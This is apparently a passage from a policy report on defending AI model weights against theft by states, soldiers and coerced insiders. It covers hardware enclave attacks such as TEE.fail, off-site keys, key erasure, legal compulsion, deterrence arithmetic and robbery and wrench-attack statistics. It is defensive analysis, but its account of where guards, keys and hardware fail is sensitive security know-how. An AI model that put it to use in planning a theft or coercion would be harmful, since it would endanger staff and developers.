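In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access extract secrets from current Intel and AMD processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of its use in a real theft, and that AMD planned no fix because it considers physical attacks out of scope. Intel (2025) took the same position. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which depends on the Intel or AMD processor beside them. So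 a remote check might approve a machine that someone had tampered with.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) says that removing the underlying weakness would require changing the processor's memory encryption hardware. It also points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack, because the attacker has to install a device on them. This may reasonably reassure most cloud customers, but it assumes that the guards keep attackers out, which coerced guards may not do.

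Newer products encrypt more of the system. Nvidia says confidential computing on its Vera Rubin NVL72 covers the whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat calls the NVL72 the first rack-scale product to do this, and Nvidia says suppliers are already shipping Vera Rubin systems. Encrypted links protect against someone tapping the connections between chips, but they do not make it safe to leave an attacker alone with the chips.

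Thiergart and colleagues noted in March 2026 that the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attack. In their draft, they call for tamper protection everywhere that weights exist unencrypted, including the cores that do the computing. They also call for accelerators that can block access by the computer they are plugged into, even if an attacker fully controls that computer. They also leave open whether such accelerators will be available in time.

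*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a second processor that supervises the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers enclosures for anything from one chip to a whole rack. Some would be tamper-evident, so an inspector could later see that someone had opened them, and others would respond immediately by disabling the chip. To protect weights, the enclosure would need to respond immediately, because an inspector who finds a broken seal can't undo the theft.

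### Keys held elsewhere and keys with no recovery route

A developer can also keep the keys away from the site. The servers would store only encrypted weights and request the key from a service in another city each time they started up. The service would check the attestation and send the key directly into the protected part of the hardware, so nobody at the data centre would hold it. If thieves unplugged and stole a rack, the machines would lose the key when they lost power, and the service would not send it again.

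This would also make a duress signal more useful. A guard's silent alarm could stop the service from releasing keys without affecting servers already running, so the attacker would see no change.

Keeping keys off site does not protect a running server that has already received its key. It also relies on attestation, which the TEE.fail attack has weakened, and it moves some of the danger to the people who run the key service. If the power and network fail together, the servers can't restart until the connection returns.

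RAND's SL5 rule against key recovery also means that nobody has recovery access for a coercer to exploit. Experts told RAND that some organisations give a few people "break glass" access to all the relevant keys, for emergencies or legal compliance. These people may work in the legal department and know little about security.

Giving each copy of the weights its own key would limit the damage if somebody lost one. If there were three copies, and each key had an independent 2 per cent chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing all three would be 0.02³, or eight in a million. But extra copies also give thieves more targets. If each copy had a 1 per cent chance of being stolen, three copies would raise the chance of a theft to almost 3 per cent.

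### Destroying the keys when an alarm goes off

Zeroisation is the automatic erasure of keys or data when a device detects tampering or receives a destroy command. Overwriting two terabytes of weights at two gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes, while overwriting a 32-byte key is almost instant and makes the encrypted weights useless, as long as no other copy of the key exists.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes an enclosure that wipes all its secrets if anyone tampers with it. The enclosure can also permanently disable the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Its trigger is self-contained so that nobody can set it off remotely. This also makes it better protection against coercion than a destroy button on a guard's desk, since an attacker could keep the guard away from the button or force them to press it.

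If a developer had 10,000 enclosures and the sensors in each triggered falsely once a century, there would be about two false triggers a week. This would be tolerable if staff could reload the affected device from elsewhere, but expensive if each false trigger destroyed a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. Linking erasure to duress alarms would be far worse, because the imaginary site with 20 mistaken alarms a year would wipe its keys 20 times a year. It makes more sense for an alarm to suspend transfers and new keys, and for a device to erase its keys only when someone opens its case.

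An interrupted training run is costly even if the developer loses no data. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, the last checkpoint is three hours old, and restarting takes two hours. A false trigger would waste $1 million of computing time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an incident. A manager who had to approve the erasure might well hesitate, which is one reason to make erasure automatic.

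Backups mean a developer loses less by erasing a copy of its weights, but they also leave other copies that could be stolen. As the Foundation for American Innovation points out, a checkpoint is both a way to recover a training run and a portable copy of the model. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post on an online forum, argues that Claude's weights are in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. If so, Anthropic would lose little by erasing the keys at one of them, but it would protect only the copy there.

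Some attackers may want the model destroyed. Thiergart and colleagues expect hostile states to have strong incentives either to acquire the most capable models or to stop rivals from having them. If a site erases its weights on alarm, a state that would be satisfied with either outcome could gain something by attacking it, whether or not the erasure worked. The developer can reduce this risk by making each trigger erase only the keys in its own device, and by keeping an encrypted copy somewhere that no alarm can affect, though that copy needs its own guards and key-holders.

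### What it costs, and the replies

Researchers would lose a lot of freedom. RAND acknowledges that many current workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, require full access to the weights and would break its SL3 rules. As an alternative, it offers an isolated room where up to 50 people could work with the weights freely but could not bring devices in or out, though it says this would cost more and be harder to scale.

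Training one model across several data centres might become impossible. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each Weight Enclave to one building and ban direct network links between enclaves, so any transfer above the cap would have to travel on encrypted drives. If two sites exchanged two terabytes of updates a day, they would send 60 terabytes a month, or 1,200 times RAND's limit for an isolated network. The draft suggests a daily exchange of drives as one speculative solution. A robber would gain little from a courier who carried an encrypted drive but had no key.

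Uptime would also suffer. Under RAND's SL5 recommendations, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a live service. A company that loses customers with every hour of downtime will be tempted to make an exception.

Supporters reply that most work doesn't need to move much data across the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues suggest putting systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave and sending out only what people need, such as combined results or answers without the model's intermediate reasoning. A powerful model could send out a brief plan for an experiment for weaker models outside to carry out. The strictest rules would apply only to models that a developer judges dangerous enough to need them.

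Proponents also argue that developers should start now. IAPS says it is easier and cheaper to build security into a data centre than to add it later, and wants governments to fund research into protecting AI chips and preventing weight theft. Thiergart and colleagues warn that chipmakers need years to develop new security features, and that AI companies must get involved while a chip's basic design is still open. A developer that wants to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 may therefore have very little time left to influence the chips it will use. If those chips lack physical protection, the developer will still depend on guards to keep attackers away from them.

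## The case that no site can hold out against a state

No company can hire enough guards to stop an army. RAND calls the most extreme way of stealing weights a "military takeover", in which attackers capture the building by force. Only states and a few exceptionally large criminal organisations could do this, but RAND thinks they would not find it too difficult, because their people train for much harder targets.

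People who think no site can hold out against a state accept that guards, quorums and special hardware are useful against criminals and some spies. But they argue that these defences can only delay a state, and delay is of little use unless somebody is coming to help. Nobody will come if the raiders are the host country's own soldiers or police. A state can also hold a building for months, bring in its own engineers and detain staff for as long as it likes, so a 24-hour delay that could ruin a kidnapper's plan would barely inconvenience it.

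A state can order the company to hand over the weights, so it may not need soldiers. A guard who resisted the order would be breaking the law, and the police would side with the state.

### Soldiers in the data centre

RAND expects soldiers who capture a site to get through physical barriers much more easily than burglars could, and to carry out more complex operations once inside. The enormous cost of such an attack and the retaliation it would probably provoke hold states back.

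RAND suggests that foreign armies might attack frontier models if these become important enough to national security, as has already happened to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Russian forces captured the plant in March 2022, and its Ukrainian staff kept running it under occupation. Soldiers can use machines they don't understand if they can keep the right people at work.

RAND's other example is the coup in Myanmar on 1 February 2021. Soldiers broke into data centres across the country at midnight and cut internet cables, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in the Taipei Times (2021). When employees at one site resisted, soldiers held them at gunpoint and smashed monitors to threaten them. The Japan Times (2021) describes soldiers ordering technicians to switch off the internet, then cutting wires without knowing what they were.

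The raids show that soldiers can quickly take over commercial data centres, but they are weaker evidence that soldiers could steal model weights. The army wanted to shut down the internet, which takes no expertise. Soldiers who can't tell one cable from another would need help to decrypt and copy a model.

The pressure on the companies' managers is more relevant. Months before the coup, the civilian communications ministry told phone and internet companies to install spyware that would let the army listen to calls without the companies' help. One executive told Reuters that the companies knew the army would be in control and "were told you could not refuse". After the coup, the army secretly ordered them to block the phone numbers of activists and lawyers, and executives who protested were warned that their companies could lose their licences. In June, a confidential order barred senior executives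 from leaving the country without permission, according to Coconuts' *Myanmar junta bars telecom execs from leaving country*. A week later, the companies were given until 5 July to finish installing the spyware.

An industry source told Reuters that everyone knew soldiers could "just come in with guns and cut the wires" if a company disobeyed, so after the first night the threat of another raid did much to make companies comply. Even so, some had not fully installed the spyware by May, about six months after the pressure began. The Norwegian company Telenor had published its concerns in December 2020, before the coup. Companies can apparently delay a state and warn outsiders, even if they can't stop it.

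### Destroying a data centre is easier than robbing it

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones directly struck two in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted their power. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, reported that the sites went offline and that the outages affected banking and payments.

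The American Security Project calls these strikes the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. It reports that Iranian state media said they were meant to find out whether the US was using the sites for military and intelligence work.

The strikes show that a state will attack a commercial data centre during a war, but not that it could steal a model from one, because a drone can destroy a server but can't copy the data on it. Depriving a rival of a model is much easier than stealing it, because it doesn't require a key, an engineer or anyone's cooperation.

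Protecting AI systems against destruction can make their weights easier to steal. The American Security Project recommends duplicating important systems in data centres hundreds of miles apart, so that they survive an attack on one region. This is a sensible way to keep a service running, but it also gives thieves more copies to target, unless the extra sites hold only encrypted backups whose keys are kept elsewhere.

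### Orders that staff must obey

Meeting SL5 does not guarantee that a site could withstand its own government, which can use the law as well as force. RAND implies this when it warns about intelligence services that use state power at home.

Some countries have key-disclosure laws, which require people to unlock encrypted data. In the UK, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities order someone to decrypt data or, in some circumstances, hand over the key. Refusing carries up to two years in prison, or five in a national security case. The law applies to people who have the key or an immediate right to obtain it. An engineer who cannot obtain the key would have a good defence, but a company whose employees together hold enough pieces of the key to rebuild it probably would not.

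China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. A developer with staff in China would have to assume that the state could call on any of them.

Orders can also be secret. A British key-disclosure order can forbid the recipient to reveal it, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. An employee who used a duress code to warn colleagues could then be committing a crime. Some technology companies have tried to get around such bans with a "warrant canary", a regular public statement that they have received no secret orders. If the statement stops appearing, readers can guess that the company has received one, much as a missed check-in signals trouble. American courts have not settled whether a government could force a company to keep publishing the statement.

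Emergency powers let a government demand more than information. The US Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other work. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use it against an AI developer.

### How the US government put pressure on Anthropic

The Pentagon had been using a version of Claude made for national security work. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next.

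On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon's contractors and other agencies from working with it, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide services without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

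By then, the government appeared to have dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. It carried out the other threat, and the courts have disagreed about whether that was legal. On 27 August, the district court ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. A week later, a Pentagon official said the label still applied (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label in a separate challenge, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

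Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision would expose companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thought in November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

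Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the Pentagon could use Claude, not about handing over the weights. The court found that the restrictions were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them through the software nor directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The case is still good evidence of how a democratic government might press a developer. The government went to the chief executive and threatened the company's business, and nobody threatened a guard or an engineer.

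In June of the same year, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after the government imposed export controls on them, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The order soon prompted a lawsuit (Hale, 2026, *'Way out of line'*). That year, the government also reportedly asked Meta to share its models for review (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*).

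In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). By October the administration had a framework but had not published the text. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the framework a de facto licensing system.

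### Whether a company should be able to refuse

Many people would say that a company should obey a lawful order. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but neither can easily do the same to a chief executive. If a model can help people build weapons, the public has a strong interest in letting officials inspect it, restrict it or shut it down. A system that no court order could reach would give its designers a power we don't normally allow private companies.

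Hegseth made a version of this argument when he told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Refusing to sell a service resists the state much less than building a machine that cannot carry out a judge's order.

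The opposite worry is that a lawful power can pass to somebody else. In Myanmar, a civilian ministry ordered the installation of spyware, and soldiers took full control of the government a few months later. Officials may also break the law, and courts can take months to decide whether they did. Anthropic waited six months for its first final ruling, and a second court reached a different result within a month. A guard facing an officer with a signed order cannot tell on the spot whether the order is lawful.

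A government can stop a dangerous model without receiving a copy, and inspectors can often test one through an interface that doesn't release the weights. A developer could therefore make a model easy to shut down or inspect on government orders, but hard for anyone to copy. If a government did demand a copy, the system could impose a fixed delay, long enough for a judge to hear both sides. The courts would still make the final decision, but an official couldn't get the weights before anyone had a chance to object. The delay would not work in a country whose courts obey the army.

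### Choosing where to keep the weights

A developer can avoid some of these dangers by keeping weights only in countries with independent courts and little risk of invasion. This is difficult because customers and governments want computing power nearby. The American Security Project notes that OpenAI's Stargate programme has active or planned data centres in countries including Norway and Japan, and that their regions face different risks, such as Russian pressure in northern Europe and territorial disputes in Asia.

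Adding countries can make the weights either safer or less safe. Suppose each of three countries has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of seizing whatever is on its territory. If each country holds a usable copy, the chance that at least one seizes the weights is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9 per cent.

If the developer instead splits the key so that shares from any two countries can rebuild it, and no country holds a usable copy, the chance falls to

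3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12 per cent.

These figures are invented, and the second applies best to a stored backup, since the local government could go after a running server instead.

Moving servers abroad also does little to free a company from its home government, which can still give orders to its executives. The June export controls suggest that the US could stop a developer from sending its weights overseas. A company that wanted to choose which government it answers to would have to move its headquarters and key staff, preferably before it had a model that any government badly wanted.

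### Protection by a friendly government

If only a state can stop another state, a developer may need a government's help. A company can't buy air defences for a data centre or threaten a foreign country with sanctions. Thiergart and colleagues think developers may need help with vetting. That help could come through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures needed to protect research know-how from leading states might be impossible without government assistance.

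The American Security Project says no US federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on data centres, because the government does not treat them as a separate sector of critical infrastructure. It wants to make them the seventeenth such sector, and estimates that they need at least $2 billion more in cyber and physical defences by 2030. No legal framework defines what the US owes to privately owned American data centres in other countries.

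Accepting a state's protection gives that state an opportunity to take the weights. A developer could limit the danger by letting soldiers guard the outside of the site without giving them credentials or keys. The soldiers could still force their way in, but they would have to do it openly, and the company could complain to a court and the press. That offers some protection in a country where those institutions work.

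### Deterrence by threat of retaliation

A government can also try to make theft too costly to be worthwhile. A simple way to express this is that a state has no reason to attack if

*pV* < *C* + *qR*,

where *p* is its chance of getting the weights, *V* is what they are worth to it, *C* is the cost of the operation, *q* is the chance that the victim identifies it and retaliates, and *R* is the damage that retaliation would do.

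Suppose a state has an 80 per cent chance of stealing weights worth $10 billion to it, in an operation costing $1 billion. Its expected gain is $7 billion. If it sends soldiers, everyone will probably know who did it, and if the chance of retaliation is 90 per cent, the victim would need to threaten about $7.8 billion of damage to deter it. If the state secretly coerces an engineer and the chance of retaliation is only 20 per cent, the victim would need to threaten $35 billion. Retaliation is therefore a better deterrent against the armed raid that site guards can't stop than against secret coercion.

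Deterrence also depends on the attacker having something left to lose. Iran struck the Amazon sites while it was already at war with the US and Israel, so the threat of military retaliation deterred it less than it would have in peacetime. And nobody is likely to retaliate on a company's behalf when its own government takes the weights.

### Not building or keeping the model

The most drastic remedy is not to have the weights. If a stolen model could cause a catastrophe and no site can protect it from a state, a developer could decide not to train it, or to wait until the security is ready. The developer could also delete old models and checkpoints it no longer needs, which would sacrifice far less.

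Waiting for SL5 might mean a long pause. The target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029, and Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the models that most need SL5 could arrive before it does.

A developer that trains a model it can't protect might be paying to build it for a hostile state. The usual objection to pausing is that this state, or a less careful competitor, would build the model anyway. That may be true, and how much a pause would help depends largely on whether rivals could build the model without stealing it, and how soon.

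### What soldiers would get from the building

Supporters of technical controls reply that soldiers can capture a data centre without getting a usable model. If the drives are encrypted and the keys are in another country, the soldiers get only the hardware. A clumsy raid may even make their task harder, because it could cut the power and make the servers lose their keys.

This reply is persuasive for stored copies, as long as they are all encrypted. It is weaker for machines that are running. A state that wanted the weights would send specialists as well as soldiers, and they would keep the power on. The weights would then be safe only if the chips could withstand a physical attack, which Thiergart and colleagues say the makers of commercial AI chips do not promise. RAND thinks that breaking into specially hardened devices is difficult, but not beyond skilled state actors. The specialists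 would also have plenty of time, unless the devices erased their keys first.

The people who control the keys must also be out of the state's reach. An off-site key service is little help if the same government can give its staff orders or arrest their relatives. Someone at the key service would also need to notice that the site had been taken over and stop releasing keys, even if the site's captured staff called to say that everything was normal.

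Delay may still protect weights better than it protects gold or plutonium, because AI models go out of date. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, and few states would now go to much trouble to steal it. A state that needed two years to get the weights out of captured hardware might end up with a model no better than one it could download for free. The theft would then not help it catch up with a rival, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be just as dangerous two years later.

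## How guards and key-holders behave when threatened

People who want armed guards expect a trained person to stand firm at gunpoint, while those who want duress signals, shared approvals or hardware that nobody on site can override expect most people to give in. Relevant evidence includes decades of criminological research on how victims react to robbers and several hundred recorded attacks on people who own cryptocurrency.

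### A simple model of compliance

Let Δ*p* be the extra chance of death or serious injury if a guard resists instead of complying, and let *H* be how much that harm matters to the guard. Let *F* be the penalty the guard expects for complying, such as losing the job, and *G* what the guard could expect to gain personally by trying to stop the theft. The guard complies if

Δ*p* × *H* > *F* + *G*.

Suppose a robber with a gun confronts a lone guard at a data centre. These figures are purely illustrative. The guard thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of dying or suffering a terrible injury by resisting, and a 1 per cent chance by obeying, so the extra risk is 9 percentage points. Avoiding that harm is worth $10 million to the guard. Complying would mean dismissal, which would cost $100,000. Stopping the robber would bring $50,000 in rewards and pride, but the guard sees only a 30 per cent chance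 of managing it, so the expected gain is $15,000. The comparison is

0.09 × $10,000,000 = $900,000 against $100,000 + $15,000 = $115,000.

The guard complies. The employer would have to raise the penalty to $885,000 to change that decision through punishment alone, and few guards could pay that much. The guard would resist only if resisting seemed to add less than about 1.2 percentage points of risk.

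This calculation leaves out the value of the weights, so the guard's own reasons are the same whether a theft would cost the rest of the world $10 million or $10 billion. Even some concern for others may not be enough to make the guard resist. If the guard would give up one dollar to save strangers $10,000, preventing a $10 billion loss would be worth $1 million to the guard. With a 30 per cent chance of success, that adds $300,000 to the case for resisting, and the guard still complies. Someone who believed that the thieves would kill thousands of people might decide differently, but few guards know what the AI models in their building can do.

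The table applies the formula to other invented cases. In the blackmail cases, the engineer would lose $2 million if the employer discovered the crime.

| Situation | Extra risk from resisting | Harm to the person | Risk × harm | Penalty plus gain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone guard at gunpoint | 9 points | $10 million | $900,000 | $115,000 | Comply |
| Guard behind cover, with an armed team | 1 point | $10 million | $100,000 | $130,000 | Resist |
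| Engineer whose child is a hostage | 25 points | $20 million | $5 million | $1 million | Comply |
| Engineer facing blackmail, 10% chance of discovery | 80 points | $500,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | Comply |
| Engineer facing blackmail, 30% chance of discovery | 80 points | $500,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 | Refuse |

Better monitoring could therefore persuade a blackmailed engineer to refuse, but hardly any penalty would stop a parent from complying when their child is in danger. An armed team might also resist a threat that a lone guard would not, because its members face less risk, even if they are no braver.

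People held at gunpoint freeze, act out of habit or lose their temper rather than doing this arithmetic. The formula is more useful for working out what an employer could change than for predicting what a particular guard will do.

### How robbers obtain compliance

A robber also cares how the victim sees these risks. Wright and Decker (1997), in *Creating the Illusion of Impending Death*, point out that an armed robber needs the victim's participation, which isn't automatic. They cite the criminologist David Luckenbill, who argued in 1981 that robber and victim must reach "a common definition of the situation".

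Robbery cases suggest that victims tend to comply when they believe four things: the robber can hurt them, the robber will do so only if they resist, they can't resist effectively, and they can do what the robber wants. A robber who seems likely to shoot anyway gives the victim little reason to obey, because Δ*p* in the formula is then close to zero.

A developer can influence some of these beliefs. Cover, weapons and colleagues make people more likely to think they can resist effectively. Splitting authority may leave an engineer unable to do what the robber wants, however frightened the engineer is.

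Some robbers use force before the victim can decide whether to comply. *Patterns of Force in Robbery* (Luckenbill, 1980) examined 257 of the 732 robberies in one Texas city over a year. In 201 of them, the robber began with an order backed by a threat. In the other 56, or 22 per cent, the robber began with enough force to incapacitate the victim. In that kind of attack, neither a guard's courage nor a duress code that the guard has to type makes any difference.

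### Whether resistance works

Robberies fail more often when the victim resists. Victims put up some resistance in 404 of a sample of 1,027 robberies. The robber failed in 42 per cent of these, compared with 14 per cent of the robberies in which nobody resisted.

Resistance may not triple the chance of stopping a robber, because people may resist mainly when the robber looks weak, and weak robbers fail more often anyway. The example below assumes that resistance has no effect. Whatever the victim does, amateurs fail 60 per cent of the time and professionals 10 per cent. Victims resist 80 per cent of the amateurs but only 20 per cent of the professionals.

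| Robbers | Robberies | Victim resists | Of these, robber fails | Victim complies | Of these, robber fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 300 | 240 | 144 | 60 | 36 |
| Professionals | 700 | 140 | 14 | 560 | 56 |
| All | 1,000 | 380 | 158 (42%) | 620 | 92 (15%) |

The totals are almost the same as the real figures, so we can't use the 42 per cent to predict what would happen if a company ordered every guard to resist, especially against professionals. This doesn't prove that resistance is useless, and it would be surprising if it were.

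The evidence on injury is also hard to interpret. Block and Skogan (1986) studied encounters with strangers using the US National Crime Survey, in which members of the public tell interviewers about crimes against them. Robbers succeeded less often against people who resisted forcefully, but these victims were more likely to be physically attacked. In 1,470 armed robberies by adult men in the same survey between 1973 and 1979, victims who didn't resist were about twice as likely to avoid being attacked.

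A larger data set, covering 27,595 crimes from 1992 to 2001, supports the opposite conclusion. It includes robberies, assaults, sexual assaults and burglaries in which the victim met the burglar. Both forceful and non-forceful resistance were associated with less injury and property loss than doing nothing.

One likely reason for the conflict is that surveys can make resistance look more dangerous than it is, since some victims fight back only because the robber is already hitting them. Interviews with robbers can help establish whether the violence or the resistance came first. *Consequences of Expected and Observed Victim Resistance for Offender Violence* draws on 104 robbers' accounts of 143 robberies, and separates force used at the outset from force used later. But robbers have a motive to blame their violence on the victim's resistance, and victims may play down what they did. Camera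 footage would be better evidence than either side's account.

Whether a guard complies, though, depends on the risk they perceive. Banks, museums and the police commonly tell people to obey an armed robber, and a guard who has heard this advice for years will probably believe it, regardless of the statistics.

Street robberies also differ from weight theft because a mugger who meets resistance can find another victim, while a team that has spent months planning to steal a particular AI model has no alternative target. We should therefore expect resistance to discourage weight thieves less than it discourages muggers.

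Evidence from banks mostly concerns whether guards deter robbers. In a 1982 study of bank offices in the Philadelphia area, the economist Timothy Hannan found that those with guards had fewer robberies. This supports hiring guards, but it isn't evidence of how they behave once a robber has drawn a gun, and many bank guards have orders not to intervene.

### Attacks on cryptocurrency holders

Cryptocurrency owners are probably a closer comparison to AI key-holders than bank customers are. Many can move a fortune from home in a few minutes, and nobody can easily reverse the transfer. The industry calls violent theft from these owners a wrench attack, after a webcomic in which someone gets past strong encryption by threatening the data's owner with a $5 wrench.

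Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, collected 105 attacks from news reports between December 2014 and October 2023. Seventy succeeded, 29 failed, and the outcome of the other six was unclear, so about 71 per cent of the attacks with a known outcome succeeded. Most of the attackers worked in groups, and the victims included people with advanced knowledge of computer security.

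This figure is only a rough measure of how many victims complied. Some attacks failed because the victim refused, but others failed because the wallet was empty or the victim gave false details, and some succeeded because the thief grabbed a phone and ran. Still, the figure suggests that threats work more often than not, even against people who lose their own savings by complying. An engineer would be giving away someone else's property, so *F* in the formula may well be smaller, unless the engineer fears prison or believes the theft would be a disaster.

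*Bitcoin 2025 Wrench Attacks* (Lopp, 2025) gives a similar success rate of 66 per cent for about 225 attacks. This doesn't independently confirm the 71 per cent, because Ordekian and colleagues took nearly all their news reports from Lopp's own list. Lopp has a commercial interest in the subject, because he co-founded Casa, which helps people split control of their cryptocurrency between several keys. But he tells his audience that wrench attacks are "an extreme edge case" and that they should worry about many other security problems first.

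#### More attacks, fewer payments

Attacks have since become more common. The security company CertiK counted 72 verified cases worldwide in 2025, up from 41 in 2024, in its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*. It counted 52 in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the first half of 2025 (CertiK, 2026). France accounted for 33 of the 52.

But the share of attackers' attempts that ended in a payment fell from 67 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2025 and 26 per cent by late June 2026. The Block reports these figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, in *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026).

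Chainalysis attributes attacks failing more often to a wave of less careful attacks in France, which has displaced the well-researched ones of earlier years, rather than to victims learning to resist. In one of the less careful attacks, in January, three men tortured a 74-year-old for 16 hours to get $3.5 million from his son, and gave up when they found out that the son wasn't a cryptocurrency trader (Fortune, 2026).

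The amounts of money loosely support Chainalysis's explanation. Attackers took $58 million of the roughly $180 million at stake in 2025, or 32 per cent, and just over $30 million of $107 million in the first half of 2026, or about 28 per cent. That share hardly changed even though the share of attackers who succeeded almost halved, as we would expect if most of the extra failures were attacks on people with little to steal. Someone trying to steal AI weights would presumably choose targets more carefully than the men who tortured the trader's supposed father.

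#### Threats to relatives

Attackers increasingly threaten someone close to the person who controls the money. According to The Block, family members and acquaintances were the targets in 25 to 30 per cent of cases by early 2026, up from almost none in 2021. In France, it put the share at more than 40 per cent. In April, armed intruders in north-west France tied up a mother, her two children and two grandparents for hours, and forced a transfer of about $820,000.

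CertiK thinks some people might put their assets ahead of their own safety, but most will abandon their security procedures if they believe a loved one is in immediate danger. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but individual cases fit it. EarlyGame, a gaming news site, reports that the French streamer Killian Desnos paid a €1.7 million ransom for a kidnapped relative even though investigators advised him not to. Desnos had professional help and time to think, which a guard facing a gunman would not have.

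Many of these attackers seem to have found their victims through leaked records. A French tax official allegedly sold files listing the names, addresses and holdings of wealthy cryptocurrency owners. Attackers could use an AI developer's staff directory in the same way if it shows who can approve a transfer of weights.

#### Delays and shared keys

In two of the cases that Ordekian and colleagues collected, the victims gave in and started transfers, but the exchanges held the transactions for 24 hours. The victims used that time to report the transfers and have them stopped. This is only two cases, but in both the delay worked after the victim had already complied.

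The evidence for shared keys is mainly expert advice. Ordekian and colleagues recommend wallets that need several signatures, partly because a victim could then plausibly say that they can't move the money alone. CertiK calls a wallet that one person can empty "fragile under duress", and recommends signers in different places, withdrawal delays and limits on the size of transfers. This advice is sensible and agrees with the calculations about quorums, but it isn't a record of attacks that shared keys defeated.

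The kidnapping of Dean Skurka, chief executive of the Canadian cryptocurrency company WonderFi, is closer to the situation of an AI executive. Kidnappers held him for a $1 million ransom in Toronto in November 2024. Skurka said that clients' funds and data remained safe (Fortune, 2024). WonderFi's controls may have prevented one executive from moving the funds, but the kidnappers may equally have wanted a quick ransom and never asked for client funds.

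Ransom victims sometimes get their money back. In April 2026, kidnappers in Malaysia demanded ten million digital dollars. The victim's family paid three million, and the authorities froze and recovered 82 per cent of the payment. An investigator helped to freeze about $800,000 of the ransom that Desnos paid. An AI developer could hope for an arrest, but it could not recover stolen weights this way, because no exchange can freeze a copied file.

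#### What the counts miss

Public counts leave out many incidents. The French interior minister reported 77 for the first half of 2026, more than twice CertiK's count of 33. CertiK includes only cases it can verify from public evidence, so both numbers may be right.

Blackmail is especially easy to miss. Ordekian and colleagues also interviewed ten people, who described 11 attacks. Victims had reported only two of these to the police. Six of the 11 involved blackmail or verbal abuse, compared with three of the 105 attacks in the news. We can't estimate a reliable rate from ten volunteers, but the difference is large, and we would expect it because blackmail victims have secrets to protect. Developers who plan around published cases will probably devote too much of their preparation to gunmen rather than blackmailers.

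Lopp, by contrast, overstates how many attacks go unreported by citing the 672 forum posts that Ordekian and colleagues found. Most of these posts discussed attacks without reporting one. The posts included 54 reports of incidents, three of which met the researchers' definition of a wrench attack and came only from the forum.

### What guards did in six raids

In several famous cases where thieves got past guards, nobody had threatened the guards, or the guards did exactly what their employer wanted. People still often say after such thefts that the guards lost their nerve.

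| Why the guards did not stop the intruders | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Securitas depot, 2006 | A manager who could not let anyone in alone |
| A policy of not intervening | Dresden, 2019, and the Louvre, 2025 | Stronger barriers or closer responders |
| Inattention | Y-12, 2012 | Fewer false alarms and working cameras |
| Collusion | An employee at the Securitas depot | Limits on what one insider can learn or do |
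| Incapacitating force | Chicago data centre | An alarm that does not need the guard |

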